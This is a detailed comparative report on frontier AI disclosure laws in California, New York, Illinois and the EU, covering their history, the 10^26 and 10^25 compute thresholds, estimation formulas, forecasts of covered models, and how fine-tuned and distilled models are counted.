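# How frontier AI disclosure laws differ: thresholds, definitions and deadlines in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

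## The four laws and how they came about

Frontier AI disclosure laws require developers of the most powerful AI models to document how they manage those models' most severe risks and to report serious incidents to a public authority. Four such laws exist, one each in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. The Californian and European duties already apply. New York's begin on 1 January 2027, and Illinois phases its duties in, some from that day and others from 1 January 2028. None of the four laws requires a government to approve a model before its release. All four involve a framework (a document in which the developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks), a report on each new model, and notice of serious incidents. The three state statutes contain all of these duties. The EU statute covers incidents, while the framework and the model report come from a voluntary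 code that accompanies it.

### Models and FLOP

All four laws regulate AI models and leave out most products. A model is the very large set of numbers, called weights, that training produces and that determine how an input becomes an output. ChatGPT, for example, is a product, and these laws regulate the GPT models inside it.

The three states regulate foundation models and define them in the same words. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The EU's term is general-purpose AI model. *AI Act* (2025), a guide by the French law firm UGGC Avocats, summarises this as a model that shows significant generality, can perform many distinct tasks however its developer brings it to market, and fits into many downstream systems, which are products that other firms build on it. Both terms cover the same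 large language models today, but the American definition focuses partly on how developers trained and designed the model, while the European one focuses on what it can do. A chess engine would meet neither definition, however much computing its makers used.

Legislators identify the largest of these models by the amount of computing used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. The state laws also count integer operations, which use whole numbers. The similar abbreviation FLOPS usually means operations per second, a measure of a chip's speed rather than of total computing. The state laws apply above 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25. A chip running continuously at 10^15 operations per second would take about three thousand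 years to reach 10^26, which is why developers spread the work over tens of thousands of chips.

### From SB 1047 to the three state laws

The state laws trace back to SB 1047, a bill that Senator Scott Wiener carried through the California legislature in 2024. It went well beyond disclosure. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to build in a way to shut them down, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-stakes settings, and he asked a group of academics to advise on an alternative.

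Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, became law exactly a year after the veto. It kept the measure of size that Newsom had criticized but dropped the shutdown requirement and the ban on risky releases. In the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the legislators credit the working group with sound principles. They also say that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The act therefore makes publishing a framework mandatory.

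SB 53 is officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA). Its main provisions are in California's Business and Professions Code, starting at section 22757.10, and its whistleblower protections are in the Labor Code. A large frontier developer (a developer of the largest models whose revenue also exceeds a set threshold) must write, publish and follow a framework. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents, a category limited to a few grave events. Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates the state's response to disasters. That office also receives large developers' summaries of the risks they find in using their own models internally. The Attorney General can sue for penalties.

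Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted that much of the bill mirrored SB 1047. Like SB 1047, the printed bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it determined which developers were covered by how much they had spent on computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text on 19 December 2025, according to the sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).

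Hochul had doubts about the bill and signed it only after lawmakers agreed to change it in the new year, according to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison of the old and new versions by the law firm Cooley. In New York this is called a chapter amendment. The governor signs a bill, and the legislature then passes a second one that changes it on agreed terms. Many chapter amendments are small, but this one, S 8828, repealed the whole article and replaced it with a new one under the same number. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026.

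The replacement text, which the New York State Senate (2026) publishes in full, follows California closely. Its opening list of AI's benefits for New Yorkers, for example, includes wildfire forecasting, carried over from the Californian findings. It drops the ban on risky deployments and the spending test. Unlike California, New York requires a large frontier developer to file a statement that identifies its owners and contact persons, renew it at least every two years, and pay a share of the cost of running the law. The act is in article 44-B of the General Business Law, sections 1420 to 1429. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, administers it, while the attorney general brings the lawsuits. The office may also write rules that add reporting duties without another vote in the legislature. Cooley points out that California's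 agency lacks this rulemaking power.

Illinois was the last of the three states to enact its law. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the state published it as Public Act 104-0538, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act's definitions come almost word for word from California's law and its ownership statement from New York's. It adds its own requirement that each large frontier developer hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. The audit requirement and the duty to publish a framework do not apply before 1 January 2028. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which is a single agency, administers the act with the state's Attorney General, and both receive incident reports.

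The audit requirement was the contested part of the Illinois bill. According to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), the industry coalition TechNet objected that it would require private auditors to make highly subjective judgments. Anthropic backed the bill and sent representatives to the signing. The bill's supporters described the California, New York and Illinois laws as a de facto national standard, estimating that the three states have about 20% of the American population but 40% of the country's AI market. The 40% is the lawmakers' own figure, but their argument hardly depends on it, because a developer publishes one framework on its website and readers in every state see the same document.

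The three state laws have a common source, so they can be compared clause by clause. Much of their text is identical, so a changed word deserves attention, though some changes look like drafting habits. The EU law cannot be compared this way because its legislators started from different concepts and finished earlier.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adopted on 13 June 2024. It covers far more than the American laws, regulating AI in areas such as hiring and healthcare and banning some uses. One chapter covers general-purpose models. Article 53 applies to every provider, meaning anyone who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. Providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Article 55 adds duties for providers of systemic-risk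 models, the most capable ones, whose failures could do harm on a large scale. These providers must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises all this. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. The Commission has not named the developers that received questions about safety and security.

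Article 55 is short and doesn't specify how to assess and mitigate systemic risks in practice. The details are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's press release on its publication, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (10 July 2025). Two of its chapters, on transparency and copyright, correspond to Article 53. The third, on safety and security, corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few providers of systemic-risk models.

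The safety chapter has its own version of the state laws' framework and model report. A signatory first writes a framework that sets the level of risk it will accept, then writes a report for each model justifying its conclusion that the remaining risks fall within that level (CSET, 2025). These documents are mainly for the AI Office. The public gets summaries at most, and only under certain conditions, which CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers a weakness of the chapter.

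The Code is voluntary. The Act lets providers use it to show compliance, and the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that it is adequate for that purpose. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than providers who prove compliance some other way. Providers that don't sign must still comply with Articles 53 and 55, and UGGC Avocats reports that the Commission has announced stricter checks for them.

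Signing the Code of Practice does not give a provider a formal presumption of compliance with the AI Act. The Act reserves that presumption for providers that follow harmonised standards, the technical norms that European standards bodies draw up. Until such standards exist, providers may rely on codes of practice to demonstrate compliance. Commentators tend to overstate the effect of signing, and CSET and UGGC Avocats both write that signatories are presumed to comply. Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* correctly states that following the Code does not by itself guarantee compliance. The difference may be slight in practice, since the AI Office is unlikely to begin with a signatory that keeps its commitments, but in a dispute a signatory could not settle the matter by pointing to its signature.

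Most of the large Western developers signed the Code. The European Commission's list in September 2026 had 21 signatories of the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, IBM and Cohere. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign, and still had not in October 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. The list has shrunk since its first weeks, when Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 names.

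A second EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, causes some confusion. More than 180 organisations had signed it by August 2026, Help Net Security reports, but signing it has no bearing on frontier models.

The table gives the formal names and references of the four laws.

| Jurisdiction | Official name | Legal reference | Who administers it | Who seeks or imposes penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
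| California (SB 53) | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Business and Professions Code, section 22757.10 onward; Chapter 138, Statutes of 2025 | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General, in court |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, as replaced by S 8828 | General Business Law, article 44-B, sections 1420–1429 | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general, in court; the office itself for missing or false disclosure statements |
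| Illinois (SB 315) | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Public Act 104-0538 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the Attorney General | Attorney General, in court; the agency itself for missing or false disclosure statements |
| European Union (AI Act) | Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 | Articles 53 and 55 for the main duties on models | AI Office of the European Commission | European Commission |

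### Commentary on the repealed New York text

Much of what lawyers and journalists have published about the RAISE Act describes the text of December 2025, which is no longer the law. Even *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from the law firm Skadden, makes this mistake. It compared the three states more than three months after the text was replaced, but gave New York the repealed test of $100 million in computing costs and the repealed catastrophe threshold of 100 people. A developer that relied on the $100 million figure, and had trained a very large model for less, could wrongly conclude that New York's law did not apply to it.

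New York's current RAISE Act does not allow the state to block the release of a model it considers too dangerous. In April 2026, however, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in the widely used AI legislation database AGORA, still described a prohibition on deployments that risk critical harm.

Neither version of New York's law requires an audit, though two sources say otherwise. WTOP News reported that New York requires a single independent audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. Cooley's comparison, otherwise among the most useful, lists a yearly audit and whistleblower protections in the original act. Neither provision is in S 6953-B, the bill cited in S 8828 as the source of the article it repeals. Both probably come from an earlier draft.

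The two texts can be told apart by their vocabulary but not by their section numbers, which the new article reuses. Section 1422 used to set the penalties and now governs incident reports. Subdivision 2 of section 1421 used to ban risky deployments and now requires a yearly review of the framework. The repealed act used the terms "critical harm", "large developer" and "safety and security protocol", and a description of New York's present law that uses them is out of date. The current act uses "catastrophic risk", "large frontier developer" and "frontier AI framework" instead.

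## The compute thresholds of 10^26 and 10^25 operations

The state threshold for training compute (the total number of operations used to train a model) is 10^26, ten times the EU threshold of 10^25, and the two also differ in legal effect.

### The legal effect of each figure

The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* and California's act, as GovBuddy reproduces it, define a frontier model as a foundation model trained using computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating ...". Illinois uses the same figure.

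The state laws include the 10^26 threshold in their definition of a frontier model, so a mediocre model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations is covered and a more capable one trained with 9.9 × 10^25 is not. The total includes operations used for any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training in which a model is rewarded for good answers) by the developer.

Under the state laws, a developer can be covered before its model reaches the threshold. The laws define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and they count the computing power that the developer "intends to use". A start-up therefore becomes a frontier developer on the day it begins a training run planned for 2 × 10^26 operations. It is less clear whether its partly trained model is already a frontier model, since that definition uses the words "was trained". This would matter if someone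 stole the weights during training, because developers must report certain thefts of a frontier model's weights.

The EU Act bases systemic risk on a model's capabilities and uses compute as evidence of them. Under Article 51, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. The Act presumes that a model above 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, and a provider that disagrees must argue from the model's actual capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on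 obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

| | State laws: 10^26 | EU AI Act: 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the figure | Part of the definition of a frontier model | Raises a presumption of high-impact capabilities |
| Very capable model below it | Not covered | Covered if it has high-impact capabilities or the Commission designates it |
| Weak model above it | Covered | Covered unless the provider rebuts the presumption |
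| Run planned to exceed it | Developer covered once training begins | Provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of expecting to reach it |

The European Commission also uses a much lower figure, 10^23 operations, to decide whether something is a general-purpose model at all. Its guidance combines that figure with the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. The provider of a model between 10^23 and 10^25 operations normally has only the basic duties of Article 53.

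The EU notice must contain the provider's compute estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. California's transparency report must give the release date, supported languages and intended uses, among other things, but it does not have to include a compute figure. A developer that estimates its run at 9 × 10^25 operations therefore does not have to disclose the calculation there.

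### Estimating the compute of a training run

Developers have to estimate their totals, since nobody counts operations one by one. According to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, the European Commission's guidelines describe two ways to do this, by tracking chip use or by calculating the operations from the model's architecture. The state definitions don't prescribe a method. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the compute behind AI models, uses the same two methods and gives the formulas in *Estimation*.

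The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from other chips, and Epoch estimates that utilisation in large training runs is typically 30% to 50%.

The architecture method, for a dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every token), is:

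training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments into which developers split text. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight and takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token. If the developer trains on the same data twice, the tokens count twice.

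Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. An H100 peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the figure used in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). At 40% utilisation the total is:

20,000 × (8.64 × 10^6) × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 6.8 × 10^25

If the model is dense, with 500 billion parameters, and the developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens, the architecture method gives 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25. The two estimates differ by about an eighth, which is close for this sort of calculation. Both are above the EU threshold of 10^25, so the developer must notify the Commission, and below the 10^26 threshold for a frontier model in California, New York and Illinois.

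That second conclusion depends on the assumed utilisation and numerical precision. Epoch's historical data show utilisation ranging from 20% to 60%, and at 60% the same run comes to 1.03 × 10^26, just over the state threshold. In 8-bit arithmetic, which uses shorter and less exact numbers, the H100's peak speed doubles, and at 40% utilisation the run would reach 1.4 × 10^26. The state definitions count operations equally whatever their precision, so a developer that switches to 8-bit arithmetic can exceed the threshold on the same chips in the same number of days.

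A mixture-of-experts architecture can lower the total. Many recent models use this design, which activates only some of a model's parameters for each token, and the formula counts only the active ones. If the 500-billion-parameter model used 50 billion per token, its training would take 6 × 10^24 operations, below both thresholds.

Developers have the logs to settle most of these questions, but outsiders usually don't. Epoch AI's database gives the number of chips for only 860 of its 3,731 models. It gives fine-tuning compute for 260. Many of the others may not have been fine-tuned, but the state laws count fine-tuning compute wherever it exists. When Epoch knows neither a model's hardware nor its architecture, it estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known.

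Epoch tested its compute estimates by hiding the true figures for some models, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated that Qwen-2.5 72B took 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. Across its database, Epoch gives 90% intervals of a factor of 3 either way for confident estimates, 10 for likely ones and 31 for speculative ones. Only the confident estimates have a margin of error smaller than the tenfold gap between the American and European thresholds.

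### How many models have crossed each line

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models with an estimated training compute of at least 10^25 operations, and another 22 that it thinks are below that threshold but can't rule out. It counts a base model and its fine-tuned variants as one model. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the count is a minimum for December 2026.

Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), have estimates above 10^26. Epoch labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative because the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25. Grok 4 is also above 10^26, at about 5 × 10^26, and a September 2026 copy of a summary by Epoch AI still gives it as the largest known training run. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, also counted recent OpenAI models among the few above 10^26 and expected other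 major developers to cross that threshold soon.

Two groups forecast these counts in spring 2025. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected that the total compute available for AI would grow about 4.1 times a year, and assumed that 40% of it would go into training released models, falling to 30% from 2027. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used roughly 90% of training compute. They ran 1,000 simulations and reported a median and a 90% interval for each year. The last column below is the difference between their medians.

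| By the end of | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 | Between the two lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 38 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 53 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 70 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 84 |

Epoch AI instead started from the largest training run. It projected how much developers would invest in that run, how much computing speed each dollar would buy and how long the run would last, then estimated how many other models would come near it in size. Its median projection was 10 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. For 2027, its cautious scenario had 10 models and its aggressive one had 80.

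The two forecasts for the end of 2026, 24 and about 30, are close, but they aren't independent because both use Epoch's database of notable models, which covers the largest models well and smaller ones less so. When Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, every actual count fell inside their intervals, but they had estimated the model's parameters from the same years, which weakens the check. Comparing their 2024 figure of 23 models above 10^25 operations with the 24 that Epoch had found is a better test, though they had fixed the size of that year's largest model in advance.

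The known counts are at the bottom of the forecast range. By mid-2025 Epoch had found 33 models above 10^25 operations and three above 10^26, including Grok 4. Kumar and Manning's lower bounds for the end of that year were 32 and 3. Releases in the second half of the year could easily have brought the totals closer to the forecast medians, but no published count confirms this. Kumar and Manning also expected about two models above 10^27 by the end of 2026, with an interval of zero to five. The largest known run is still half of 10^27.

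Part of the shortfall may be real, because Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. Secrecy probably explains another part, since the same report found that developers increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, both of which the architecture method needs. The forecasts of rapid growth haven't failed, but nobody outside the companies can say whether 15 or 40 models are now above 10^26 operations.

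Neither forecast gives the number of models the laws will cover. For instance, Kumar and Manning point out that the EU would not regulate a model available only in China, and that it was unclear whether image and video generators counted as general-purpose models.

### Developers covered only by the EU figure

Some of the models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations are older or smaller models from leading American developers. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 operations, GPT-4o with 3.8 × 10^25 and GPT-4.5 with 6.4 × 10^25. OpenAI is still a frontier developer if any of its other models passes 10^26, but California requires a transparency report only for a new or substantially modified *frontier* model. A leading developer could therefore release a new model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and owe documents to the AI Office but no transparency report in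 California.

The other group would be outside the state laws. On Epoch's mid-2025 estimates, it included Mistral AI in France, Zhipu, ByteDance and Huawei in China, the Saudi oil company Aramco and the chip maker Nvidia. Their largest listed models ranged from 1.1 × 10^25 operations (Huawei and Aramco) to 3.6 × 10^25 (Zhipu). These companies are well funded and train large models from scratch, but are some way behind the leaders. Some may have passed 10^26 since. Aramco and the Chinese companies have EU duties only for models they place on the EU market.

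For companies this close to 10^25 operations, the compute estimate can determine whether a model is covered. Epoch estimated 1.1 × 10^25 for the first Mistral Large from the reported cost of training and the price of renting chips. If the true figure were 10% lower, the model would fall below the threshold. Inflection AI announced that Inflection-2 took 10^25 operations. If that figure was exact, the model was not covered, because the presumption applies only above 10^25.

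### Whether the gap matters less each year

The tenfold gap between the thresholds has largely lost its importance for the largest developers as training runs have grown. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about five times a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest runs grow tenfold in about 17 months. The AI Index gives a slower rate of 3.3 times a year since 2022, which implies 23 months. The first known models above 10^25 and 10^26 operations, GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok-3 in February 2025, were also 23 months apart.

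The difference between the two thresholds will continue to matter for other developers. Kumar and Manning forecast more than six times as many models above 10^25 as above 10^26 at the end of 2025, and only twice as many at the end of 2028. But they forecast that the number of models between the thresholds will rise from 38 to 84 over the same period, as cheaper computing lets more companies train at that scale. By then, the models between the thresholds will mostly come from companies that trail the leading developers.

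Developers are also getting more capability from the same compute. Epoch AI cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. At those rates, a capability that first took 10^26 operations would take 10^25 between 1.4 and 3.9 years later. A company two or three years behind the frontier could then match an earlier frontier model, including any dangerous capabilities, without reaching the states' 10^26 threshold. The EU's 10^25 threshold would cover that company for a while longer.

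The leading developers have also shifted spending away from pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, on large amounts of text. Each new GPT model used far more pre-training compute than the last until GPT-5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that continuing the pattern would have taken about 10^27 operations, and that OpenAI instead used less pre-training compute than it had for GPT-4.5. If Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, GPT-5's pre-training took fewer than 10^26 operations. Whether GPT-5 is a frontier model would then depend on how much compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning, which the company has not published.

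*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives this shift as an example of how a legal proxy can go wrong. Early rules relied on pre-training compute, but reinforcement learning and test-time compute (the computing a model uses to produce an answer) have become more important. This criticism applies only partly to the four laws. The state laws expressly count reinforcement learning, and the EU counts cumulative training compute, so a developer can't avoid either threshold by moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning. The laws do leave a gap for test-time compute, also called inference compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing rules based on compute thresholds and finds none that attaches a duty to inference.

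### The case for and against compute as a measure of risk

The main advantage of compute is that a developer knows it before training starts, from the planned number of chips and length of the run, whereas capability tests need a model to test. The state laws cover a developer for the compute it "intends to use", and the EU requires developers to notify the Commission of a model that is expected to reach 10^25 operations. Both rules depend on knowing the figure in advance, so neither could use a test score instead.

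Supporters of compute thresholds also distrust tests for dangerous capabilities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that these tests can't detect failures nobody has thought to look for, and that regulators should instead use an objective, measurable input, even if it is an indirect one. Compute is also harder to hide than most inputs, because few companies make the chips. Kumar and Manning endorse a more modest version, in which compute is a first filter for picking out models worth a closer look. Epoch's benchmark method gives this some support, because it can estimate a model's compute to within a factor of about two, which would not be possible if compute and performance were unrelated.

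Training compute is only loosely related to capability, and the relationship changes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The paper also lists ways to gain capability with little training compute. Developers can fine-tune an existing model, usually with less than 1% of its pre-training compute, or use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. They can also use more compute on each answer, by letting the model reason at length or by generating many answers and keeping the best.

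Some of those techniques weaken a compute threshold more than others. Fine-tuning and distillation need a strong model to start from, and the developer of that model is often already covered. Using more compute for inference is harder to deal with. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that leaving inference out makes policymakers underestimate a model's impact, and recommends a metric that includes it. But whoever runs the model chooses how much compute to use on each answer, and if the weights are public, the developer never learns the amount. A threshold that included inference would lose the main advantage of training compute, which is that the developer can calculate it beforehand.

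DeepSeek is the usual example of a developer that compute thresholds miss. The Carnegie Endowment observes that its models fell below California's threshold in 2025, although tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) than comparable American models. No DeepSeek model is among the 33 on Epoch's list above 10^25 either. The main difference between the legal texts is that the Commission could still classify an efficient DeepSeek model as having systemic risk because of its capabilities, while the three states would need to change their definitions. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that additional legislation may then be needed.

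*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the academics advising Governor Newsom, saw merit in training compute as a threshold but advised against using it alone. The state laws add a revenue test for their heavier duties. This test exempts small companies that meet the compute threshold from those duties, but it doesn't extend the laws to dangerous models trained with less compute.

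Disclosure duties probably give companies little reason to stay just under a compute threshold, although Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry about this incentive, which it calls a regulatory cliff. A company that can pay for 9 × 10^25 operations can also pay to write a transparency report, and it could lose far more by training a weaker model than it would save on paperwork. The incentive would be stronger if the laws restricted releases, as SB 1047 would have done.

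A fixed threshold can also cover too many models, and this problem gets worse over time. A threshold that covered a handful of models in 2025 could cover 81 by the end of 2028, according to Kumar and Manning's median forecast. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that the law's scope could widen in this way. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), published more than a year after the law passed, still lists which companies California's law should cover among its design choices.

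Kumar and Manning considered a threshold that rises with the largest training run. It would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far, and they forecast that it would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. The largest known run used 5 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold today would be 5 × 10^25, between the American and European figures. A model with a dangerous capability would drop out of the rules once someone trained a large enough successor, even though it was no safer. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the danger comes from being ahead of other models or from what a model can do on its own, which Kumar and Manning leave open.

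## Fine-tuning, distillation and models built on other models

A compute threshold is easy to apply when one company trains a model from scratch and never changes it, but many models are built on others. A firm may download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) and train it further, or train a small model on a large one's answers. The state laws are not clear about whose computing operations count toward the threshold in these cases.

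### The state rule and its two readings

All three state laws use the same sentence to define which computing operations count towards the total. In the Californian text, as reproduced by GovBuddy, the total covers the first training run and later work such as reinforcement learning or fine-tuning, along with "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A company that does all of this itself adds up its own operations. When a second company modifies the model, the sentence can be read in two ways. On a whole-history reading, the second company adds its operations to the first company's total. On an own-compute reading, each company counts only the operations it carried out.

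The definition of a frontier model favours the whole-history reading. It covers a foundation model that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, whoever did the training, and the "preceding foundation model" need not be the developer's own. Some law firms' summaries also favour this reading, perhaps by accident. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* both paraphrase the sentence about the preceding model but omit "the developer applies", the words in it that best support the own-compute reading.

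The definition of a frontier developer weighs against the whole-history reading. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and California's wording is the same. A firm that downloads weights has not used the computing power that produced them. Even if its modified model counts as a frontier model, the firm may not be a frontier developer, and because the duties fall on developers, nobody would have any duties for that model. A supporter of the whole-history reading could reply that the clause refers back to the frontier model definition, which includes the original training run, but that stretches the words "the person has used".

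Illinois leaves that clause out. The Illinois General Assembly defines a frontier developer as a person who trains, or starts training, "a frontier model using computing power that meets the technical specifications". This could refer to the computing power used in that person's own training or over the model's whole history, so the whole-history reading is most plausible in Illinois.

The consequences also favour the own-compute reading. If a company publishes the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, then on the whole-history reading a student who fine-tunes it on one chip has trained a frontier model and could owe a transparency report. The word "material" might exclude trivial changes, but not a serious project by a small firm, and California's legislators said in their findings that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The drawback of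 the own-compute reading is that a wealthy company could use 5 × 10^25 operations to make the same open-weight model much better at biology or hacking, and the state laws would not cover the company for that work.

The own-compute reading is probably right in California and New York, but the question is more open in Illinois. New York's office could settle the question for that state, because it can make rules to implement the whole article.

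The statutes add affiliates' revenue together but have no matching rule for compute. If a developer counts only its own compute, two sister companies might therefore try to avoid the laws by sharing a training run. In New York and Illinois, the two would probably count as one "person", which both states' laws define to include a "group of persons acting in concert". California's list of definitions has no entry for "person".

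### What counts towards the EU total

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) answer most of these questions for the EU. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that departs from them risks enforcement action.

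The guidelines date from 18 July 2025. The web page that offers them for download, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives the July 2025 date. Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on the subject to 18 July 2026, but the year is probably a mistake. The Commission promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology made that necessary. It may amend or withdraw them, but there is no good evidence that it has done either.

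To check a model against the 10^25 threshold, a provider adds up its cumulative training compute. The general rule is to include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The guidelines then sort the common cases:

| Compute spent on | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the weights | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible | Yes, including discarded data |
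| Training existing weights that the provider merges or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |

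Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100, because the provider needed all of them to find the ten. It does not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because a provider may be unable to tell that data apart from other public data.

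The row on existing weights covers a question the state laws leave open. A company that starts from someone else's weights must count the compute used to produce them toward the model's total. Whether the company is then responsible for the model depends on a separate rule about downstream modifiers.

Providers may use any estimation method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A provider could therefore estimate 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, just above the threshold. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring the total for as long as the model is in use, since later training can raise it above the threshold.

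### When a downstream modifier becomes a provider

In principle, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Few firms could apply that test confidently, so the Commission added a numerical indicator. A modifier counts as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

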